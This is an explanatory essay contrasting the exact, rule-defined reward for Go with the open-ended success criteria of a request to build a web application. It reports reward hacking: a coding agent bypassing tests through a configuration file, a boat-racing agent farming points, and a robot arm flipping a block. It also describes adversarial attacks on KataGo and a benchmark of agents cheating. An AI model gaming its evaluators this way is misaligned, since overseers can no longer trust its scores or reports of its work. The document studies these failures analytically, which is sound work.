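# Why a reward is easy to specify for Go and hard to specify for building a web application

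## Rewards, evaluators and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. A reinforcement learning system must instead discover which actions lead to reward by trying them, and the reward may come long after the action that led to it.

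Some of reinforcement learning's best-known early successes came in board games, including Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, which eventually played better than the best human players. Barber and Denain, in a survey of the industry for the research group Epoch AI, recount that since OpenAI's o1 model, AI companies have also used reinforcement learning heavily on language models, starting with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. What a system learns depends on how it is scored. In Go, the score is who won, but for a request such as "build us a booking site", somebody has to decide what to measure and how.

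### The loop in a board game

The loop has four steps: attempt, score, adjust and repeat. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with tic-tac-toe. Their program plays X and keeps a table of its current estimates of the chance of winning from every possible position. Positions with three Xs in a row have the value 1, while those with three Os, or with a full board and no winner, have the value 0. All other positions start at 0.5, which is a guess.

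An attempt is one game. On most turns the program picks the move that leads to the position with the highest number. Now and then it picks a different move at random, because otherwise it might never visit positions that it currently underrates. This rule for choosing the next move is the program's policy. The score comes from the final board. The adjustment changes the table: after each non-random move, the program shifts the number for the earlier position a little way toward the number for the later one,

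$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

where $S_t$ is the earlier position, $S_{t+1}$ the later one, $V$ the number in the table and $\alpha$ a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the program wins directly from a position that stood at 0.5. That position rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. In the next game that goes the same way, the position before it rises as well, from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games the effect of the win works its way back to the opening moves.

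The numbers converge on the true chances of winning under best play if the opponent never changes and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. A table is enough for tic-tac-toe, but backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, so Tesauro used a neural network that could estimate values for positions that had not come up in training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later used a network for a similar purpose in Go.

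### The loop in a model that writes code

A language model produces text piece by piece. Before reinforcement learning begins, it learns to predict large amounts of existing text and code, in a stage called pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, which means it chooses what to write or which command to run next, given the task and everything that has happened so far.

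*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs this loop. Each task consists of a report of a software problem, a copy of the code from before the repair, and a set of tests. The model attempts the repair in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run commands and edit files over many turns. When the model stops, the training system applies its changes to a fresh copy of the code in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. The test results determine the score. The adjustment then alters the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that control its behaviour, and the loop starts again. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026.

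Amazon's runs have no table of positions to correct, so they adjust the model by comparing several attempts at the same task, using an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In a simple version, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If three of eight attempts pass their tests, the average is 0.375. Passing attempts then get +0.625 and failing attempts get −0.375, and training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time.

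### Reward, evaluator, intent and proxy

The reward is the number that training tries to increase. It may attach to a whole attempt or to a single step. For chess, Sutton and Barto regard +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else as the natural choice. In their tic-tac-toe example, a draw counts as badly as a loss, so the program gains nothing by settling for a draw. Designing a reward for code involves similar choices. *ExecVerify* (2026), which presents a training method for code models, uses the share of tests passed, so a program that passes seven tests out of ten gets 0.7. The same program would get 0 under an all-or-nothing rule, such as the one in *LEGO-RL* (2026), which gives a single 0 or 1 at the end of each attempt.

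An evaluator is any procedure, human or automatic, that judges or scores a finished attempt. Amazon's tests are one example. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes a smaller one, in which a model extracts details such as the date and province from military press releases about Afghanistan, and a few lines of code compare its answers with an answer key. One entry in the key spells a province "paktya" where most entries have "paktia", so the evaluator marks a model wrong on that entry for correctly giving the usual spelling.

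That is a false negative, a good attempt that the evaluator rejects. A false positive is a bad attempt that the evaluator accepts. Yan and colleagues look for both before training by checking that a known correct repair passes the tests and that an empty repair, which changes no code, fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repair tasks, the empty repair passed in two cases. They also found that 15 of the 500 known repairs passed under some running conditions and failed under others, even though the code was identical. Of those 15, 11 failed when the sandbox had no outgoing network access.

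An evaluator can be used without a reward. For example, a laboratory may run the same tests only to rank finished models, with no training involved. A single reward can also combine several evaluators, for instance by giving 30 per cent of the weight to programmed checks and 70 per cent to a model judge. A model judge is a language model that grades the attempt, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

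Intent is what the person who set the task wants, including what they have not said. A dentist who asks for a booking site does not want two patients booked into the same chair at the same time, but would probably think this too obvious to mention. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a written request as a "lossy projection" of the intent behind it. The losses include unstated requirements, constraints the person took for granted, and alternatives they considered and rejected without recording them.

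A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) recounts an experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Sutton and Barto warn of the same problem in chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them but still lose the game.

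A test suite is a proxy in this sense. It tries a program on some inputs, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that the program can pass and still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out. Replacing the tests with a model that has learned to predict good code removes the limit on coverage, but the model only approximates correctness.

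The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified when its score $\tilde r(x,y)$ fails to preserve the order in which $r^*(x,y)$ ranks results, where $r^*(x,y)$ is how good a result $y$ really is, given a request $x$. By this definition, a proxy's scores can be badly wrong without doing harm, as long as better results always score higher. But if a worse booking site outscores a better one, training pushes toward the worse one. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains reward by exploiting the gap between proxy and intent. An earlier coding agent in Amazon's system did this by using a test-configuration file to bypass the tests.

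"Reward", "evaluator" and "proxy" name roles, and one thing can fill more than one of them. The dentist's developer might write twenty tests for the booking site. The tests are an evaluator, and the share of them that pass is a proxy for what the dentist wants. If a model is trained to increase that share, the share is also the reward.

### Judging a finished attempt and predicting an unfinished one

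"Evaluator" can be confusing because it has another common use. In chess programming, an evaluation function estimates who stands better in the middle of a game. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a value function, a learned estimate, made partway through an attempt, of the reward still to come. The tic-tac-toe table is a value function, while the rule that three in a row wins is part of the evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a reward model, which scores complete answers, as answering "How good is this whole answer?" and a value function as answering "How much reward remains from here?"

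The distinction matters for code because attempts are long. Consider two attempts that both fail their tests. In one the model reproduced the fault, found the part of the program responsible and ran out of time; in the other it browsed unrelated files. Both get 0. A value function could tell them apart well before the end. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, define the ideal one for this setting as

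$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,y = 1 \mid h_t\,]$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to turn $t$, and $y$ is 1 if the finished repair passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The probability assumes that the current policy carries on from there.

Their method approximates this by having a model judge score unfinished attempts against rubrics. A stronger model writes the rubrics beforehand by comparing past attempts and their test results. In the training experiments, the rubric scores and the final test results agreed on which of two attempts was better in only about 60 to 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training on these early scores still worked about as well as training on complete attempts (51.6 against 49.7 per cent of held-out tasks solved) and used roughly half the tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

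So a mediocre value function can be useful, but it cannot replace the evaluator, because it is a prediction of the evaluator's result. Sutton and Barto point out that without rewards there could be no values. The method of Yao and colleagues fits this point, because the rubrics came from attempts that tests had already scored. If the tests for the booking site never check for double bookings, even a value function that predicts the test results perfectly will miss them. The terms are clearest when "evaluator" refers to the judging of finished attempts and "value function" to the estimate made during an attempt.

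### The parts of a web application

A web application is a program that people use through a browser, and its parts run in several places. Code in the browser displays the pages and handles layout, buttons and forms. Code on a server receives each request, reads or changes the data stored in a database, and sends back a page. *Client-server overview*, on the web developer reference site MDN, follows one request through these steps. The server may also keep track of who has logged in and restrict what each visitor can see, according to MDN's *Introduction to the server side*. Outside services often handle payments and email. When a patient books a dentist appointment, for example, the browser sends the form to the server, which looks in the database for a free slot, charges the card through a payment company, writes the booking into the database and sends a confirmation email. The patient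 then sees a page that reads "Booking confirmed", but the page could look the same if the server had charged the card and failed to store the booking. Programmers call the information a system holds at a given moment its state, and much of a web application's state never appears on the screen.

Such connections are common in the applications that people ask for. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 plain-language descriptions of applications for models to build, such as a tool for approving purchases and a service for reserving parking spaces. Of the 100 applications, 28 need payments, email or both. In the 13 that need both, the records of the separate services must also agree with one another.

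### Three claims

The view that reinforcement learning suits Go and struggles with web applications consists of three claims:

1. The rules of Go supply the reward. Anyone who has the rules and a finished game can work out the score, and a higher score is what the player wants.
2. A request for a web application supplies no such reward. The request leaves open which finished applications would count as successes, so someone has to construct an evaluator, and the evaluator measures a proxy.
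3. This gap limits what reinforcement learning can do outside games.

A reward is easier to specify for Go than for a web application, but this difference may not limit what models can learn very much. A flawed proxy may be good enough to train on, and skills that a model learns on tasks with reliable scores may carry over to tasks without them.

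## Why the reward for Go is easy to write down

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to them, and tries to control more of the board than the opponent at the end. Official rule sets differ mainly in how they count this control. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* gives a version in ten short rules, meant to contain only the information a computer needs.

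### Scoring a finished board

Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the game ends when both players pass in succession. A player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that "reach" only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path leads from it to a stone of that colour, going up, down or sideways through empty points only. Here is a finished game on a 5 by 5 board, with X for Black and O for White:

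```
    a b c d e
5   . X O . .
4   X X O O .
3   . X X O O
2   X X O O .
1   . X O . O
```

The count goes like this:

1. Black has 8 stones on the board and White has 9.
2. The empty points a1, a3 and a5 touch only black stones, so Black gets 3 more.
3. The points d5, e5 and e4 form one empty area, and every path out of it ends at a white stone. The points d1 and e2 also touch only white stones. White gets 5 more.
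4. Black has 11 and White has 14, so White wins by 3.

In serious games White also gets a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. A fractional komi such as 6.5 makes a tie impossible. Sixteen lines of Python do the whole job, for a board of any size:

```python
def score(board, komi):
    total = {"X": 0, "O": komi}
    for start in board:
        owners, seen, queue = set(), {start}, [start]
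        while queue:
            x, y = queue.pop()
            if board[x, y] != ".":
                owners.add(board[x, y])
                continue
            for p in ((x+1, y), (x-1, y), (x, y+1), (x, y-1)):
                if p in board and p not in seen:
                    seen.add(p)
                    queue.append(p)
        if len(owners) == 1:
            total[owners.pop()] += 1
    return total
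```

The code contains no knowledge of how to play Go well, and this can lead to odd results. Suppose there is also a black stone on e5 when both players pass. Black now has 12 points, from 9 stones and 3 empty points. The empty points d5 and e4 reach both colours and count for neither player, so White drops to 11 and loses. Any experienced player can see that the stone on e5 is doomed, but it still counts under these rules unless White captures it. If White plays on and fills e4 and d5 while Black passes, the stone is captured and the count returns to 14 for White and 11 for Black. Filling those points doesn't reduce White's score, because a point is worth the same to White whether it holds a white stone or is empty and surrounded.

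### Win or loss as the whole reward

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its reward as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given once at the end of the game. The program got nothing extra for capturing stones or winning by a large margin. DeepMind used Tromp-Taylor scoring during training because scores under the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. A limit of 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, kept games from going on forever.

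AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or about 19 per second. A second run, with a larger network, produced 29 million games in about 40 days. No person judged any of the games in either run. After 36 hours, the program from the first run was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

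A single number at the end of a long game is not much guidance for choosing move 40. AlphaGo Zero got around this by learning a value function. Its neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: a set of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ for the next move, and a value $v$, which is an estimate of the final result on the scale from −1 to +1. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with the network's help, and this search yields better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game is over, the program goes back to every position and attaches the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then reduces

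$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value toward the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. The third keeps the network's weights, $\theta$, from growing too large.

Suppose ten games pass through positions that the network does not distinguish, and the player to move wins seven and loses three. The average of the first term is smallest when $v$ equals the mean result, (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, which corresponds to a 70 per cent chance of winning. The tic-tac-toe program adjusted each position toward the estimate for a later position, whereas AlphaGo Zero compares every position directly with the final result. Both programs base their estimates on scores that contain no error.

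To save computing time, Silver and colleagues had the program resign when its value function's estimate fell below a threshold. In 10 per cent of games they made it play on regardless, to measure how often it won after its estimate had fallen below the threshold, and they set the threshold to keep that share below 5 per cent. The estimate is a proxy for the real score, but an unusually safe one, because the real score was always available to check it against.

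The program also learned to pursue intermediate goals that nobody had rewarded. After three hours of training it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its play took into account which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Training on the actual result worked better than training on imitation of strong players, which was a proxy for winning.

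### Judging an unfinished board

Estimating who is ahead in the middle of a game had been the hard part of computer Go for decades. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, called it "undoubtedly the biggest obstacle". They considered applying a simple count of points, much like the one above, to the current board, but this gives correct answers only when the players have filled in the board so completely that nothing is left in doubt. That takes about 720 moves on a full-size board, while human games stop after about 250, and no computer could search hundreds of moves ahead to reach such positions.

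Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that Go was difficult for programs because its positions are hard to evaluate. The number of possible positions doesn't explain the difficulty. Chess has more of them than 9 by 9 Go, about $10^{50}$ compared with $10^{40}$, yet in 2001 chess programs could beat the world champion while 9 by 9 Go programs remained weak. On the full-size board, strong human players could beat the best programs even after giving them a head start of more than twenty stones.

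Programmers tried to write the missing judgement by hand. The program Explorer, described in Müller's *Counting the Score*, divided the board into zones, gave full weight to points it classed as safe and less weight to those it classed as promising, and added up the results. Such a sum misses many good moves. For example, a move that defends against a hidden threat may appear to lose points. Müller also argued that a program should estimate its chance of winning rather than its expected margin. A player should defend when comfortably ahead but may need to gamble on an all-out attack when behind, and a program that maximises points can't get both cases right. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who later replicated AlphaGo Zero, quotes similar code from the program GnuGo, with hand-picked bonuses of 10 and 20 for particular patterns. GnuGo was weaker than about three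 quarters of casual human players.

The first big improvement came from a method that used much less knowledge of Go. To evaluate a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with random moves, scores each final board and takes the average. The random games are badly played, but the rules give an exact score for each final board. Programs that combined this method with a search through possible moves became stronger than about 90 per cent of casual players. AlphaGo Zero replaced the random games with its own increasingly skilled ones and stored what it learned in a network. In both cases, exact scores for finished games gave the programs as many correctly labelled examples as they had time to generate, so a computer could learn the hard task of judging who is ahead.

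A reward that is easy to write down can still have bugs in its implementation. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* recounts finding and fixing many faults in the replication, including some in the scoring of unusual endgames. Each fault had a definite correction because the rules determined the correct score.

### Why there is nothing for the score to miss

The rules of Go define what counts as a win. Without them, a pattern of black and white stones is neither a win nor a loss. Philosophers call such rules constitutive, meaning that they create the thing they govern. A speed limit is different, since people could drive without it. The score in Go also differs from a thermometer reading, which can be wrong because the temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it. If White has 14 points and Black has 11 under the agreed rules, White has won. Someone can miscount or write scoring code with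 a bug in it, but a correct count determines who won.

Go has several rule sets, and the choice among them is a human decision that sometimes changes who wins. Once the players have chosen, though, there is no uncertainty about how to determine the winner. Taylor argues in *The game of Go* that the ten Tromp-Taylor rules are the "real" rules and that everything else is a matter of human convenience. Whether or not that is true, writing down the reward only requires the players, or the programmers, to pick one set and stick to it.

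A more serious objection is that people want other things from a game besides winning. An adult teaching a child may want a close game that the child wins, and a program trained on +1 for a win and −1 for a loss would be poorly suited to this. The rules of Go define winning, but they don't determine whether someone wants to win. The reward worked for AlphaGo Zero because DeepMind wanted a program that wins, which is the outcome the rules define.

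### Dead stones under the Japanese rules

Japanese rules use territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones, but not the stones a player still has on the board. If the players agree that the doomed black stone on e5 is dead, White gets three points of territory and one for the prisoner, four in total. If White has to play two moves to capture it while Black passes, those moves fill in two points of White's territory, and White gets only two points. Capturing a stone to prove it is dead can therefore lose points, so the players need to agree on its status without playing the moves. Under the 1989 version of the rules, two passes stop the game, but it ends only when both players confirm which stones are alive and which are dead.

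Players usually agree on which stones are alive and which are dead. When they don't, playing on may change the result. *Life and death dispute under Japanese 1989 rules* (2017), a discussion on a Go forum, points out that the rules define "alive" and "dead" but contain no procedure for settling such a dispute, which seems to leave it to the referee. Professionals have also disagreed about whether a game was over. *History of Topics 2002* (2002), from the Nihon Kiin, the Japanese professional Go association, describes a game between Ryu Shikun and O Rissei in the Kisei, a major title match. Ryu thought only neutral points remained and said, "It's finished, isn't it?" O did not reply. A few moves later Ryu overlooked a threat, tried to take a move back and learned that O had never agreed that the game was over. The game recorder could not confirm what O had or hadn't said, and O asked for the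 referee. According to *The history and evolution of kyu rank in Go game*, a forum discussion, Ryu lost six stones and O won.

*Efforts at Formulating the Japanese Rules* traces the association's written rules to older disputes over unusual positions in games played in 1928 and 1948. The verdict in the 1928 game was that White had won but Black had not lost. Another dispute led the association to set up a reform committee in 1962.

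So the reward for Go is easy to write down only under rules that don't depend on human agreement. This is a minor limitation, because programmers can choose such rules, as DeepMind did, or add rules until a computer can apply territory scoring. KataGo's Supported Go Rules, written for a strong open-source Go program, end the game at once under area scoring (the Tromp-Taylor method) but add two "cleanup" phases under territory scoring. In both cases the programmers settle disputed questions about scoring before training starts and don't have to consult anyone about individual games.

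### The programs that beat KataGo

KataGo learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained only to beat it. Training the first attacker took about 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

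The attacker secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, with what looked like an overwhelming lead, passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Because the scattered stones were still on the board, the empty points around them connected to stones of both colours, and KataGo scored nothing for those points, just as White scored nothing for d5 and e4 in the small example. Human players would have removed the scattered stones and declared KataGo the winner.

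The scoring was correct here, even though it may seem to have missed the real winner. KataGo's policy made a mistake by passing early, and it lost the game it was supposed to be playing. Wang and colleagues reject the suggestion that KataGo passed early because it was playing by human conventions, since they had turned off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo also received the scoring rules as an input and had trained on games under variants of the same rules.

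The follow-up supports that reading. The researchers changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker that doesn't use the scoring trick but lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures it. This attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above human strength, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and beat a top KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

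The weakness has proved difficult to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: extra training on hand-made examples of the attack, nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute won 81 per cent of games, although it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays equally strong copies of itself may rarely reach positions that would expose a shared blind spot.

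An exact reward gives a correct score for every game the program plays. But the program gets no scores for kinds of games that never come up in training, and its value function can be badly wrong there. The KataGo results show that a perfect reward is not enough to make a player reliable, but they don't show that the reward for Go is hard to specify.

### A boat race with the wrong points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to maximise the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean racing well, but players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no direct reward for getting closer to the finish. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went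 the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Like Go, CoastRunners has clear rules and an exact, automatic score. OpenAI's program was very good at collecting points, but OpenAI wanted it to win races, and the points were only a proxy for that. The example shows that a game's reward is easy to specify only when the score its rules produce is what the designer wants.

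Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as reward shaping, which means giving rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. In the simplest safe form of shaping, each intermediate reward equals the change in some measure of progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the situation before a move and $s'$ the situation after it. A boat that circles back to its starting point then loses as much reward as it gained. The targets in the lagoon gave rewards again on every lap, so circling became better than finishing. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem by having no intermediate rewards.

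Krakovna and colleagues contrast such failures with Move 37, which an earlier version of AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Go experts and turned out to be pivotal. Both programs found something their designers had not expected, but the surprise in Go was welcome because the only way to get the reward was to win.

### The properties that make Go convenient

The cases above show that Go combines several distinct advantages. These advantages overlap with the five properties that the AI researcher Jason Wei lists for tasks whose solutions are easy to verify.

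1. The outcome has a definition, and it is the outcome the designer wants. CoastRunners meets only the first half of this condition.
2. Scoring is exact and cheap. A short program reads at most 361 points and always gives the same answer for the same board. Amazon's software-repair tests are automatic too, but their verdicts sometimes changed with the running conditions.
3. A new attempt can start instantly. Clearing the board removes every trace of the last game, so thousands of games can run side by side without affecting one another. An application with a database and outside services takes more work to restore.
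4. The world of the game is closed. AlphaGo Zero could place a stone or pass, and nothing else it did could influence the score. This is a property of the setup, and a designer can lose it without changing the rules of Go. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat to get a better score, asks agents to win Go games from favourable positions against KataGo, and gives them tools for opening files and sending requests to other software as well as for making moves. Its designers had to keep KataGo's files and a list of known good moves outside the folder that the agent can see.
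5. An opponent of matching strength is always available. At the start of AlphaGo Zero's training, both sides played at random, and one of them still won every game. Self-play therefore always yields a winner and a loser to compare, whereas a language model may fail every attempt at a coding task. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and nobody has to design harder tasks. The ring attack on KataGo suggests that this convenience has a price, since a copy of the program is likely to have the same blind spots.

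## Why a request for a web application does not define success

Suppose a tennis club's committee asks a developer to "build a site where our tennis club's members can book courts." Dozens of different sites would fit this request, but the committee would be happy with some and annoyed by others. Unlike the rules of Go, which determine which finished games are wins, the request doesn't determine which finished sites are successes. Computer scientists and planners were writing about this kind of difference decades before anyone trained a language model.

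### Problems that come with a test

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If the solution is incorrect, the test may either reject it or run forever.

Being well-defined has nothing to do with being easy. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. McCarthy treated the test as a function $f$ and the desired result as a number $r$, so that solving the problem means finding an input $x$ for which

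$$f(x) = r$$

A machine that has the test can solve any solvable problem of this kind by trying every candidate in turn. Because the test may never finish on some candidates, the machine runs it for a few steps on each one, moves on, and returns later to run it further. McCarthy compared this to looking for a mathematical proof by checking all possible English essays. A weakness of this search is that it has no measure of how close it is to a solution. AlphaGo Zero's value function provided such a measure for Go.

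McCarthy added that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. In his example, answers can be more or less satisfactory, but nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. The tennis club's request is similar, because the committee has no procedure for finding out whether the working site a developer delivers could have been better.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

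Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, called problems that lack this kind of definition "ill structured". *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. The others include being able to represent every possible state and move, and to predict exactly what each action will do in the outside world.

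Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem was an architect designing a house. At the start there is no definite test for a good design, and nobody could list all the structures and materials that the architect might consider. The client mentions a budget and the size of the family. Further conversation adds detail, but Simon thought the goals would still be very incomplete.

Simon thought house design was still within the reach of AI. Architects divide a house into parts, many of which are well-structured problems, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside. A developer can likewise divide a booking site into parts such as a login page, a calendar and a confirmation email. But Simon also pointed out that work on one part can undo an earlier part, and that a requirement nobody remembers never gets applied. The finished house can then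 pass every check people think of at the end while violating a requirement they imposed at the beginning. An evaluator made from a list of checks can miss a requirement in the same way.

Simon also denied that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and even counted chess as ill-structured over the course of a whole game. His reason was that no program can calculate the best move, so a program has to rely on estimates and revise them as the opponent replies. This makes it hard to choose moves, but checkmate still determines who has won, so the contrast between Go and a booking site remains. The architect has a similar difficulty in choosing what to do next, and also lacks a test for the finished house.

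In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called problems such as poverty or where to put a freeway "wicked", meaning tricky. They contrasted these with "tame" problems such as finding a checkmate in five moves. Several of the ten properties of wicked problems they listed apply to software.

Wicked problems have no stopping rule, so a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. A developer could likewise always do more work on the booking site. Solutions are also better or worse rather than true or false, and several people may be equally entitled to judge them. The club's secretary may want less paperwork, a member who plays every day may want to book a month ahead, and a member who plays twice a year may want a court to still be available. Solutions also can't be tested immediately, because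 their consequences take time to appear. A booking rule that looks fair in March may turn out over the summer to shut out everyone with an office job.

Rittel and Webber also argued that, in optimisation, someone has to decide which plans are allowed and how to measure their performance before a computer can search for the best one. They called this "the wicked part of the problem" and thought it probably mattered more than the search. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the measure of performance, so by their account the hard part comes before training starts.

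A booking site is a much milder problem than poverty, and some of the ten properties hardly fit it. Rittel and Webber thought that every attempt at a wicked problem leaves permanent traces, as a freeway does, and that each problem is essentially unique. A developer can change a website in an afternoon, and one tennis club's needs are a lot like another's. In training, attempts are even easier to discard, since a computer can build thousands of sites and delete them. But they are easy to discard partly because no club spends a summer using the sites, so the slow consequences that worried Rittel and Webber never occur and can't affect the score.

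### Lehman's three kinds of program

The software researcher Meir Lehman applied a similar distinction to programs in 1980. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises the three types:

- An S-program has a specification that completely defines what it must do. Examples are finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The programmer only has to meet the specification.
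- A P-program solves a problem in the real world. It may be possible to state the problem precisely, but the solution has to be an approximation, and people judge it by how well it works in practice.
- An E-program carries out some human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models. Examples are operating systems, stock trading systems and the software that runs a business.

Lehman classed a chess program as a P-program. The rules of chess are complete, and we can even write down a procedure for perfect play, which is to list every game that could follow from the current position, then choose the move with the best result if both sides play perfectly from there. There are far too many games for any computer to do this, so real chess programs approximate it and are judged by how well they play.

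AlphaGo Zero is a P-program for the same reason. But the short program that counts the points on a finished Go board is an S-program, because the rules define its output exactly. DeepMind could therefore use this scoring program, which was simple to get right, to train a program that nobody knew how to write.

The tennis club's site is an E-program, so its specification does much less to determine whether it succeeds. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a review of Lehman's paper, explains that an E-program can be formally correct but useless, or violate its specification and still satisfy its users.

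E-programs also change the activity they are part of. If the site releases Saturday's courts at midnight on Monday, a few keen members will stay up and take all the morning slots. The committee may then want a limit on bookings, which it had no reason to want before. Lehman proposed a law that programs used in the real world must keep changing or become steadily less useful. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested this law and seven others on 705 releases of nine open-source projects, with a combined history of 108 years. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine projects. This supports Lehman's prediction that programs keep changing, though a program can change for reasons unrelated to its users' wishes, such as a new version of the operating system it runs on.

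Like Simon, Lehman thought that large systems have well-defined parts. He argued that an E-program can always be divided until every module can be written as an S-program. The booking site, for example, needs a function that reports whether two bookings overlap. A developer can test that function exactly, so reinforcement learning could use an exact reward for writing it. But members may still dislike a site made of correct modules, because someone had to choose the modules and what each should do, and could have chosen badly.

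### A dozen questions about the tennis club

The committee's one sentence leaves a lot open. Here are twelve of the questions that a developer would have to settle, with or without noticing. Any competent developer would probably answer four of them in the same way without asking:

1. Can two members book the same court for the same hour? No.
2. Can a member book an hour that has already passed? No.
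3. Does the site have to work on a phone? Yes, because many members will book from one.
4. Can strangers see members' phone numbers and email addresses? No.

Five more depend on how the club wants to run itself:

5. Who counts as a member? A family subscription might or might not include the children, and someone has to remove people who stop paying.
6. How far ahead can members book, and how many bookings can each of them hold at once?
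7. How late can a member cancel, and does cancelling late cost anything?
8. Can members bring guests, and do the guests pay?
9. Can members see who has booked the other courts? This helps people find partners, but it also shows when they will be away from home.

The committee would probably not think of the last three until it had tried a version of the site:

10. What happens to the Tuesday doubles group, which has had court 2 at six o'clock for years without anyone writing it down?
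11. What happens when it rains? The groundskeeper used to phone people, and now everybody assumes that the site will tell them.
12. How does the secretary make bookings for members who refuse to use a website?

The sorting is rough, and even the answer to the first question has exceptions. If the club's coach gives a group lesson and eight parents each book a place for a child, the club wants all eight bookings for the same court and hour.

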